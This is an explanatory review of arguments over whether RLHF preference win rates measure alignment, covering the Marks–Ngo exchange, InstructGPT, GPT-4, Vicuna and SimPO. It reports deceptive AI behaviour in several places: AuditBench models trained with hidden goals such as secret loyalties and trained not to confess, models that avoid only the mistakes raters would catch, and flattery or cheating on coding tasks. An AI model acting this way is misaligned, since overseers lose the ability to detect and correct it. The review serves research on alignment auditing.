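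The fullest early statement of the technical objections was *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), published by Casper, Davies and colleagues in July 2023. It divided the method's problems into tractable ones, which better RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that was no longer RLHF. The paper acknowledged that this distinction was not sharp.

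"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" lists people's inability to evaluate difficult work as a fundamental limitation. In one experiment it cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. In another, people overlooked security holes that coding assistants had introduced. Because a reward model learns what people approve of, a language model can be rewarded for output that people approve of but that doesn't benefit them.

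Because comparisons don't record how much better one answer is, they can also favour the worse choice. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always values action A at 1. The evaluator values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. B is worth 4 on average, four times A's value. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model that always chose A would have a higher win rate than one that always chose B.

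Their list of tractable problems includes the one closest to Wentworth's dashboard, the use of human approval both to train models and to test them. They presumably consider this problem tractable because developers can supplement approval with tests that don't depend on it.

Collecting more comparisons averages out raters' random errors, but if raters keep making the same mistake, it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of objections to the method, quotes a warning that people make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".

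Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by treating preference data as a kind of opinion survey. The people who take part may differ from those who don't, and their answers may depend on the order of the options. A larger sample removes neither problem. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. Researchers must then choose which set to align a model with, and more data of either kind won't settle the choice. Much of the paper, though, is about a different worry, that models tied to human preferences will miss scientific truths that people don't find useful. That worry has little to do with whether a model does what its users intend.

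Raters may want the wrong thing, or they may want the right thing but be unable to tell whether they got it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) draws roughly this distinction, between misalignment from a badly chosen objective and misalignment from missing information. He adds that the people whose approval counts may not be the people a system affects. Better instructions or a more representative pool of raters could fix a bad objective or a bad choice of people, but neither lets a rater see a flaw that the answer doesn't reveal.

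Casper and colleagues thought RLHF had clear advantages and didn't want developers to abandon it. They quoted Christiano's description of it as a "basic solution", and warned that relying on it without other safety techniques risked "doubling-down on flawed approaches". Developers have since found other training signals for some tasks. Rodemann and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that learned to reason from rewards assigned by fixed rules. This works where a rule can check the answer, but the fundamental problem concerns work that is hard to check.

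Their survey supports the complaints about validity and optimization. It contains little about attention, apart from the remark that researchers had published relatively little systematic work on RLHF's flaws despite the method's popularity.

### How a benchmark can entrench a research direction

The complaint about attention comes mostly from critics of benchmarks in general. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks "determine the type of systems that are built" because laboratories that beat the best existing score win praise, downloads, citations and public trust, so researchers design systems that can compete.

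Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a more specific mechanism, which they take from a 2021 paper by Dehghani and colleagues. When one benchmark dominates a field, it favours methods that already suit its quirks. Using several benchmarks doesn't fully solve this, because researchers can then report the ones on which their model happens to do best. By the same reasoning, judging alignment research by win rates would favour methods that change how answers read. A technique for detecting hidden goals might leave every answer unchanged, so its win rate against the unmodified model would be 50%.

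*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that a benchmark can change what researchers take the target to be. In Goodhart's law, by contrast, the target stays fixed while the proxy drifts away from it. Kalaitzidis thinks researchers build systems that do well on a test, point to those systems as examples of the ability, and end up defining the ability as whatever the test detects. If alignment researchers came to use "aligned" to mean "preferred by raters", they could no longer discover that win rates failed to measure alignment.

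Kalaitzidis's worked example is a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that doesn't involve win rates. Their new AI design would keep learning from experience without people managing its training. They suggested testing it by how many attempts it needed to learn a task, compared with a person, and how many hours of exposure it needed to learn language as well as a child. Kalaitzidis objects that a conventional system might reach the same numbers by other means. The three researchers depart from the dominant approach but would judge their design by that approach's standards.

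This analysis of one proposal doesn't establish how often the trap occurs. Kalaitzidis's framework also requires a claim about how a system works inside, which many claims about alignment don't include. To his credit, he says the framework should be abandoned if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions just as well as the tests it recommends.

One reply accepts that researchers neglect what they can't score, but concludes that the sensible response might be to score more things. Nguyen suggests, for example, that AI systems may remain poor at continual learning over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related case for starting with alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, then using the results to help with conceptual work that is harder to evaluate.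 On this view, researchers can reasonably work where they can get feedback, provided they eventually move on.

### Marks and Ngo on whether alignment needs a number

In August 2025, Sam Marks and Richard Ngo argued about whether alignment auditing should have a progress metric. In this part of alignment research, investigators examine a model for hidden goals and other concerning behaviour. Marks, a co-author of Casper's survey, was by then at Anthropic, and Ngo had previously worked at OpenAI.

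Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, began with the complaint that in alignment research "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". People who design reinforcement learning algorithms do know, he said, because they agree that raising a certain number is probably progress. He listed four costs of having no such number:

- It is hard to grow the field, because newcomers don't know what to work on.
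- Nobody can tell which lines of research are paying off, so people argue about it instead.
- Researchers defer to a few prominent figures, who disagree with each other and may be wrong.
- Researchers can't tell whether a project is going well until they publish it and see how others react.

Marks's proposed number comes from a game in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw. An AI agent that hasn't been told about the flaw investigates the model many times, with and without a particular tool. If the agent succeeds more often with the tool, the tool counts as progress. An auditing researcher's job would be to raise that success rate on a standard set of tests. Marks claimed only that the metric had "the right shape". He cautioned that only one high-quality test of open-ended auditing existed, that the tests would have to change along with AI, and that tools might work on planted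 flaws but not on natural ones.

Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" was a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science, especially what Kuhn called revolutionary science, introduces new concepts that no existing score can compare with the old ones. He thought alignment was a serious problem because machine learning researchers pursue better scores without trying to explain how artificial minds work, so he considered it backwards to make alignment research more like the rest of machine learning.

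Marks answered that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 with an unprecedented explosion. He conceded that a scientific revolution might change which problems matter. But he said this was an objection to setting researchers any concrete problem in advance, and that Ngo hadn't explained why problems with numerical scores were worse than others.

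In his second comment, Ngo wrote that the larger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand what it will solve. His example was that predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He wanted junior researchers to believe that their job was to understand misalignment, not to optimize somebody else's proxy, and he thought that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. He also argued that a productive young field should have all four of the drawbacks Marks had listed. In his view, newcomers ought to be unsure what to work on because the subject is confusing, and good researchers judge their own work by how well it predicts reality, whatever their peers think. He thought it would have been wrong to ask Einstein to choose a metric for physics theories so that the field could grow faster.

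Marks strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said he had often criticized colleagues for proposing bad problems. He was proposing one particular metric after long thought, rather than calling for metrics in general, which he expected would go badly. Ngo had not said what was wrong with that metric. Ngo had argued that the four drawbacks are normal in a young field, but that didn't mean an advance that removed them would be bad.

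Ngo didn't reply to Marks in that thread, and neither had answered the other's best point. Ngo never explained why success at finding planted flaws would be a bad target, nor did Marks explain how a field could tell that a metric had become a bad measure once many people's careers depended on it. Ngo also cited Strevens, the philosopher whose "iron rule" Hardt uses to defend benchmarks. Both readings have some basis, since the rule requires scientists to settle arguments with evidence but doesn't establish whether a test that the community chose in advance is good evidence.

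Other commenters did discuss the specific metric. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the AI systems that concerned him most. Fabien Roger thought the hard part was building good test models, and that a tool that raised success from 50% to 60% mattered much less than one that obviously solved a case. One commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* said that even an audit that always found the planted flaw wouldn't give much assurance, because a dangerous system might exploit whatever the test missed. Another sided with Marks, arguing that Ngo's trust in feedback from reality assumes results are easy to verify, which in alignment they often aren't.

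In March 2026, Marks and others built a version of the metric, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the models found the behaviour about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this above 50%. Some tools that reliably produced the right evidence on their own hardly helped the agent, which used them too little or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. Researchers would have missed this if they had tested only the tools, which supports Marks's view. But success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the flaws into the models. That supports Greenblatt's worry, since nobody knows which training method, if any, resembles the way natural flaws arise.

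### How far the exchange applies to win rates

Marks's metric is also a kind of win rate, but it counts how often an agent finds the right answer, which the experimenters know because they planted the flaw. A preference win rate has no known right answer to check against, so Marks's defence of his metric doesn't apply to it.

His list of problems is more relevant here. Preference metrics did give newcomers something to work on and let a team check a project before publishing it. But Marks wrote his complaint in 2025, after win rates had been a standard measure of success for three years. An alignment researcher in the post's imaginary conversation concedes that RLHF currently works well for aligning models, but adds that the models still sometimes flatter users or cheat on coding tasks. If a strong supporter of metrics thought the field still couldn't measure its progress, win rates can't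 have provided an agreed standard for alignment as a whole. They may still have provided one for the narrower job of training models to follow instructions.

Ngo's argument applies to win rates because it applies to any score chosen in advance. That breadth is also a weakness, since the argument would count equally against ImageNet, which did help an unfashionable idea win acceptance. To show that win rates in particular were a bad metric, critics need a reason that doesn't apply to every score.

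### Whether the objection proves too much

Every science relies on imperfect measures. As Nguyen points out, nobody can test an AI system on every possible input, so any benchmark stands in for a larger set of situations, and success on it may not carry over to them. Image classifiers, for example, recognized cows much more easily on grass than on a beach. That was a reason to test them with more varied pictures rather than to give up on testing.

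Wentworth raised a version of this objection to his own argument, noting that organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replied that organizations do hide problems, that the public often learns of them only after a disaster, and that no disaster of this sort has yet been able to kill everyone. His reply is about how much is at stake with future AI, and it gives no particular reason to think that the win rates of 2022 were misleading.

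The critics' better answer is that alignment is largely about the cases raters can't judge. Anyone can look at the beach photograph and see the cow. In most fields, somebody can eventually compare the proxy with what it stands for, even if it takes decades, as it did with the harm from leaded petrol. But aligning a model includes making it do what people intend when they can't easily check, and researchers lack that comparison in those cases.

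Kalaitzidis proposes that a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed property can pass it. Suppose one model tries to do what its users want, and another gives exactly the same answers whenever a rater could catch it doing otherwise. On prompts that raters can check, each model has a win rate of 50% against the other, no matter how many raters take part.

Win rates barely register rare failures, even when raters can recognize them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment researchers have to show that hazardous behaviour is absent and put a limit on the worst case, whereas most AI research reports average performance. A win rate is an average, so if one answer in a thousand is disastrous and raters always notice, it falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the standard error of about 1.5 points in a test with a thousand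 comparisons. Counting failures directly is better but requires many trials. A developer who sees none in 1,000 independent trials can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

This answer keeps the critics' argument from proving too much, but it also narrows their case. It gives them no objection to win rates where users can judge the result, as most of OpenAI's customers could in 2022. People can also be helped to judge more. OpenAI's readers found more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to help them, and planting flaws gives auditors known answers to check their findings against. Both are ways of measuring, so the critics' best answer supports Marks's search for a better test more than Ngo's preference for doing without one.

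## How each side read the progress reports of 2022 to 2024

From 2022 to 2024, supporters and critics of preference metrics were mostly looking at the same published results. Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT in early 2022, and Bai and colleagues followed in April with Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. That spring, several groups released open chat models that seemed to come close to ChatGPT. Two of the best known were Vicuna, from a university team called LMSYS, and Guanaco, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues described in *QLoRA*. In 2024, *SimPO*, by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, was one of several papers in which a model with 8 billion parameters outranked versions of GPT-4. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

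| Report | Judges | Prompts | Opponent | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 contractors | requests from OpenAI's customers | GPT-3 | preferred 85% of the time |
| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers | prompts from hired writers | the writers' own answers | preferred about 57% of the time |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | paid labelers | 5,214 prompts from OpenAI's users | GPT-3.5 | preferred on 70.2% of prompts |
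| Vicuna | GPT-4 | 80 questions | ChatGPT | 92% of ChatGPT's total score |
| Guanaco | GPT-4 | the same 80 questions | ChatGPT | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score |
| *SimPO* | GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval's 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | 44.7% win rate, corrected for length |

### InstructGPT

In the best-known InstructGPT result, labelers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. It still won 71% when the researchers added text before each request to encourage GPT-3 to follow instructions. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

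Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more for users than making a model 100 times bigger. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. They inferred that, for the time being, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. In August, OpenAI estimated that the work had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback and hoped the result would persuade other companies to invest in alignment.

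The InstructGPT team also complained about proxies, but it meant academic benchmarks. When the team trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, labelers preferred the output of a model that had only imitated contractors' demonstrations. The team thought this was partly because academics test what is easy to measure, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing. In early 2022, then, the win rate looked like a way to replace a misleading proxy.

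Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, took the same view on the day of the release. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), he wrote that academic benchmarks might be a poor proxy for what businesses want, and he called InstructGPT "safer and more trustworthy". Jan Leike of OpenAI was more guarded, telling Kahn that InstructGPT hadn't completely cracked the alignment problem and would "still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic". He added that it followed instructions so well that someone could easily make it more racist or sexist.

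*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an enthusiastic blog post from soon after the release, argued that even people with no interest in alignment should pay attention, since the small model had achieved "equal performance" with about a hundredth of the parameters. It also called for research to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the human data.

Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers, but "equal performance" is a stretch. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, the small model did slightly worse than an ordinary GPT-3 of the same size. The larger InstructGPT models improved on this test, so the model in the most famous comparison was the exception. InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two tests of reading comprehension.

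OpenAI's release page, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives averages across model sizes that complicate the picture. The middle column is for models trained to imitate demonstrations but not yet trained on preferences.

| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
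| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

The row on made-up facts covers tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT invented facts less than half as often as GPT-3, a comparison the paper's summary emphasized, but more than twice as often as the models trained only to imitate people. The engineer Chip Huyen pointed this out in a 2023 essay on RLHF and noted that labelers still preferred InstructGPT. Labelers had flagged the made-up facts themselves, so they could see at least some of these errors, but other qualities outweighed them across all the prompts.

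The TruthfulQA row favours preference training, though perhaps by less than it seems. Ouyang and colleagues thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated InstructGPT's gains. When people scored the answers, the improvement was "small but significant".

The paper acknowledged much of what critics would later say. It described the models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and said that perhaps their greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but not without that request, and they produced more than GPT-3 when asked to be as biased as possible. The paper also said that the models had been aligned with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the team's own labelers and researchers,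 and not with human values in general.

One of the faults on the list is a small case of overoptimization. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a fairly clear answer. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows, which led the labelers, and then the reward model, to reward hedging.

In August, OpenAI said InstructGPT was still "quite far from fully aligned". Customers had complained that it was less creative, a fault that public benchmarks had missed. This helped supporters argue for learning from users, but critics could use it too, because the model had won most of its comparisons despite losing something users valued.

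Some alignment researchers objected to the vocabulary more than the data. In a later forum discussion, several recalled complaining at the time that calling existing models "aligned" would cause confusion. One traced the usage to InstructGPT's release and another to a 2021 OpenAI paper. Ouyang and colleagues, however, had defined an aligned model as one that was helpful, truthful and harmless, and they tested each of these in some way. Their results support the claim that RLHF made models more helpful to people like the labelers, but their evidence on truthfulness is mixed, and they found no significant improvement in bias.

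### What Leike inferred from InstructGPT

Leike, one of the project's two team leaders, thought its success was evidence about alignment in general. In the summer of 2023 he told Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that InstructGPT had worked much better than he had ever hoped. He accepted that its methods would not align a system far smarter than people. But he argued that OpenAI's success with the models of the day had to be a reason for optimism, because failing to align even those would have been a reason for pessimism.

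The logic is sound. If failure would have lowered the chance that alignment is manageable, success must raise it. The two changes can be of very different sizes, however. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that aligning much smarter systems is manageable or very hard. If it is manageable, they expect RLHF to work on GPT-3 with 95% probability, and if it is very hard, with 80% probability, since GPT-3 is weak either way. Success then raises the chance that alignment is manageable from 50% to only 54%:

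0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Failure would have lowered their estimate of the chance that alignment is not very hard to 20%. But if they had given RLHF only a 40% chance of working on GPT-3 if alignment were very hard, success would have raised that estimate to about 70%. So the strength of Leike's argument depends on how surprising InstructGPT's success would have been if alignment were very hard.

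He had some reason to be surprised. When he worked on the 2017 paper that introduced deep learning to this kind of training, he thought it more likely than not that the team wouldn't get the method working so well in the time available. On the other side, a defender of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about alignment, answered a similar argument by saying that people there had also expected GPT-3 to learn to give approved answers to simple ethical questions, and had never thought that was the hard part. On that view, GPT-3's good behaviour is almost no evidence about the hard part.

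Leike had set out his reasons for optimism at greater length in December 2022, in an essay that Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces in part. They included evidence from experiments and OpenAI's ability to make "iterative, measurable improvements". He also warned readers not to get carried away, because AI systems weren't yet smarter than people, so the real problems hadn't arrived. He said anyone building a new system would have to show that it was sufficiently aligned. He acknowledged that alignment researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI's metrics pointed in the right direction, but thought they could at least verify progress on its shorter-term goals.

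One critic, who spent about a week writing a response to OpenAI's plan, liked the aim of building AI assistants for alignment research and agreed that researchers could check how well InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed people's preferences. But the critic mainly feared a future system that understands its situation, seeks power and deceives its developers, and evidence that labelers found InstructGPT more useful did little to ease that fear. The critic wanted OpenAI to name metrics that could detect deception, or to explain how it would find them.

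Another commenter complained that OpenAI's August statement used "we believe" four times without giving reasons for those beliefs. Leike's December essay was partly a response to such complaints. John Wentworth had argued that RLHF hides the faults raters overlook. The essay couldn't have satisfied him, because a model with well-hidden faults would also win its comparisons.

By 2023 Leike himself was describing the problem in similar terms. He told Wiblin that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes people would find, so it might learn to avoid mistakes in general or only the ones people would catch. He called this distinction important but subtle. He also wanted developers to use separate methods for training a system and checking the result, for the same reason that teachers don't hand out the exam in advance. InstructGPT's main test met this standard only in part, because it used new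 prompts but relied on the same kind of judgment the model had been trained on.

Leike conceded this point about the headline result, telling Wiblin that if you train a model on human preferences, "of course, it's going to be better for human preferences". He concluded that developers should obviously have been training on preferences all along, because they want systems that people prefer.

He also told Daniel Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that RLHF "just won't scale". To align a superintelligence, he would want much more confidence than a set of empirical tests could provide, perhaps from some kind of formal proof. He called alignment "still so vague and confusing", with experts disagreeing about the most promising directions. The InstructGPT paper had described the same confusion when it introduced its evaluation. Leike was one of the people who had done most to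 raise win rates, and after they had risen for more than a year he apparently still saw that confusion.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai and colleagues mostly compared their models with one another, using as a baseline a 52-billion-parameter model that had learned to behave as if its prompt were full of good examples. For their most striking result, they hired professional writers with good records to compose exemplary conversations between a person and an assistant, then had their own model answer the same prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time (the paper also gives 56%).

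The team urged caution about this result. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" that a model could easily answer well, and many conversations didn't seem like ones where an assistant would be of much practical use. After hundreds of hours with their models, the researchers thought they could easily write questions on which people would win more often. They expected a skilled human assistant to still be considerably more useful.

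The numbers also didn't fit on one scale. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time, but preferred a model trained only for helpfulness to the writers 51% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the helpful and harmless model should then beat the helpfulness-only model about 55% of the time. But when crowdworkers compared the two for helpfulness, they preferred the helpfulness-only model. The team explained that the writers' prompts differed from what crowdworkers usually asked, and drew the writers' Elo score as a wide band on its chart.

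Some of the paper's other evidence is more troubling for preference metrics. Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though the team had told them that lying isn't helpful and a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to check. In another example, the model's answer about the origin of the word "gaol" is subtly wrong in ways that most readers would miss without a reference book. The paper concludes, in bold, that once errors become subtle enough, raters no longer penalize them properly, and the model's incentives "may no longer be aligned".

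Reward models made the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's researchers wrote pairs of answers to test whether reward models favoured helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and the best model chose correctly 86% of the time. In three cases it was wrong with high confidence, and each time it scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of not knowing.

Bai and colleagues nevertheless came close to the optimists' view of how the field should develop. They wanted a simple baseline method, so that researchers could compare new techniques with it and adopt the ones that made systems safer. They released their preference data, and argued that keeping such data private would make it almost impossible for a wider community to test safety claims. They also worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". No win rate could establish that an assistant was aligned in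 the sense they gave in a footnote, which was "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally", and not just in its behaviour in some limited contexts.

No outside supporter or critic seems to have analyzed the 57% figure from that spring in detail. The paper gives good reasons to treat it as a rough tie with the writers on easy prompts. Its worked examples of raters choosing the wrong answer had a more lasting effect on the dispute, and they were published by a team that wanted the method to succeed.

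### GPT-4

By March 2023, a preference test was a small part of OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement. OpenAI collected prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and its commercial service, then removed the sensitive, very short and very common ones. Labelers saw answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in random order, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought the user would have wanted. They chose GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. The margin of error is about 1.2 points if the comparisons are independent.

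OpenAI presented this as a substantial improvement in following users' intentions, which is close to a definition of alignment. But GPT-4 was also much more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had used RLHF on both. Users who ask for code will prefer the model that is better at programming, even if its developers have learned nothing new about alignment. In the InstructGPT experiments, researchers could compare versions of the same model before and after RLHF, but the 70.2% figure doesn't separate gains in alignment from gains in capability. Outsiders couldn't separate them either, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

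Other parts of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* do compare the model before and after this later training. Its average score on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but its calibration got worse. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it considers 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right. GPT-4 came close to this after pretraining but was noticeably further from it after the later training. The win rate did not show this decline, which matters to users because they need to know how far to trust an answer.

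OpenAI also reported gains on tests that didn't rely on preferences. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's own tests of factual accuracy, and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for content the company had banned. These results are better evidence of alignment than the win rate, though some of the gain in accuracy could come from greater knowledge.

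The win rate itself attracted little argument, and there seems to be no record of how any named supporter or critic of RLHF interpreted it. Leike did ask publicly that month whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy, since "this is quite immature technology and we don't understand how it works". He evidently didn't think that success with users had settled that question.

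### Vicuna, Guanaco and the imitation audit

In the spring of 2023 the argument turned to the work of much smaller teams. LMSYS made Vicuna by training the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The training cost about $300. GPT-4 then scored Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS announced "90%* ChatGPT quality" and, in the note for the asterisk, called the test fun and non-scientific.

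A ratio of total scores is easy to misread. If a judge gave ChatGPT 10 and Vicuna 9 on every question, Vicuna would have 90% of ChatGPT's score and a win rate of zero. In fact, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions, so its win rate was at most 45%, even counting ties as half. That is still very good for such a cheap model.

Guanaco came out in May. Dettmers and colleagues trained its largest version, which had 65 billion parameters, in 24 hours on a single graphics processor. It reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the same 80 questions. Their paper was mainly about a way to train large models with much less memory. They wrote in the abstract that current chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy, and they published examples chosen to show where Guanaco failed.

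Other readers were less cautious. That same month, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked memo by a Google researcher, argued that open models were quickly closing the gap with the leading companies, and used Vicuna as one example. The memo was about competition and didn't defend preference metrics as a measure of alignment, but it did assume that a model that scored nearly as well as ChatGPT was nearly as good.

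Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues tested that assumption in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained their own models on ChatGPT's answers, varying model size and the amount of data. At first they were impressed too, because the models seemed far better at following instructions and crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

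Gudibande and colleagues then gave the models tests with known answers, including factual questions and programming problems. On tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, the models had closed little or none of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT. More imitation data didn't raise the crowdworkers' ratings and sometimes made the models worse at factual questions. The researchers concluded that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without its accuracy, and that crowdworkers often hadn't noticed.

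Of the five cases, this is the one in which the critics' reading was most clearly right. Still, starting from a larger model improved both the ratings and the factual scores, so the audit didn't show that ratings were meaningless. Raters could apparently detect some of the improvement from a better underlying model, but they missed much of the difference between an imitation and the original.

The audit is also weaker evidence about RLHF than people sometimes assume. Vicuna and the audit's models learned by copying answers, without a reward model or training on comparisons. Gudibande and colleagues found a weakness in how people were judging chat models, but they didn't test whether preference training has the same effect as copying.

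The two ideas soon merged. In a lecture for his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that around 2023 the method got a reputation as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed an answer's tone, layout and length without adding any ability. He cites the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis as the strong version of this view. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA* (2023), arguing that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Their evidence also came from preference tests. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people rated its answers as equal to GPT-4's or better 43% of the time.

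Lambert responds to the dismissal with "Boooo" and points out how far this kind of training has come since. That progress is a fair reply to the claim that training after pretraining can only change style, but it doesn't make the ratings of spring 2023 any more reliable.

### Small models that outranked GPT-4

Meng, Xia and Chen wanted to simplify DPO, the method that trains directly on stored comparisons. DPO needs a copy of the starting model to measure how far training has moved each answer's probability. SimPO does without the copy and minimizes this quantity instead:

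loss = −log σ( β × [ s(preferred answer) − s(rejected answer) ] − γ )

Here s is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The researchers choose β and γ, and γ sets how large a lead the preferred answer should have. Averaging makes long and short answers easier to compare. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the total log-probability is about −69 for an answer of 100 tokens and −139 for one of 200, but the average is −0.69 for both.

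They applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For each training prompt, the model wrote five answers, and a separate ranking model picked the best and worst to form a pair. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the finished model's answers on AlpacaEval, so no person compared answers during this last stage of training or in the benchmark.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 44.7% after AlpacaEval's correction for length. On the public leaderboard, it ranked above Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, and above the March 2023 GPT-4, which had about 35%. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the small model would therefore beat the older GPT-4 about 60% of the time.

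In the same paper, however, the SimPO model won only 33.8% of the time on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts and uses that older GPT-4 as its baseline. The model therefore outranked GPT-4 on one test and lost to it about two times out of three on another. Both results could be right because the prompts differ, but together they rule out any simple claim that a model with 8 billion parameters had overtaken GPT-4.

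Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other training methods, starting from the same models, and found that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The benchmarks were best suited to this kind of comparison, in which only the method changes. They also noted that SimPO does nothing specific to make a model safe or honest, and that it could make models worse at mathematics.

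No prominent supporter or critic of RLHF seems to have commented at the time on SimPO's place on the leaderboard. The paper's text supports a modest reading, that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, rated responses from models trained with SimPO above those from models trained with rival methods. That is progress on the problem the researchers set themselves. They left the benchmark designers to determine whether GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were a good guide to what people intend.

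### Agreement about the numbers

The two sides rarely disputed a win rate. The closest thing to a correction concerned InstructGPT's automatic TruthfulQA scores, which didn't come from a preference test, and the InstructGPT team accepted it. Gudibande and colleagues obtained high ratings for their own imitation models before explaining why they distrusted those ratings. The critic of OpenAI's plan accepted that labelers found InstructGPT more useful, and Leike accepted that RLHF wouldn't be enough for systems people can't supervise.

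The two sides disagreed about what the numbers were evidence for. In the imitation case, an experiment could settle the disagreement because the two readings predicted different results. If Vicuna and similar models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, they should have done nearly as well on factual questions. If they had mostly copied its style, they should have done much worse. A few months after people began claiming that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, results came out that counted against the claim.

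InstructGPT could not settle the disagreement between Leike and his critics. Both sides expected a model of GPT-3's ability to behave better after training on people's judgments, but disagreed about systems that didn't exist yet. More labelers or prompts would have narrowed a margin of error that nobody was arguing about. To make progress, they needed a test of the kind Kalaitzidis later proposed, which a model would fail if it had only learned to please its raters.

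## Did results from different papers add up?

Accurate win rates don't always add up to knowledge. For one group to build on another's results, scores have to be comparable across papers. Rankings of models or methods have to stay the same when the judge or prompts change, as both eventually do. And other teams have to be able to reproduce a reported improvement using the same method.

### Baselines, judges and noise

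InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 isn't comparable to the small SimPO model's 44.7% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard mostly solved this problem by giving every team the same test.

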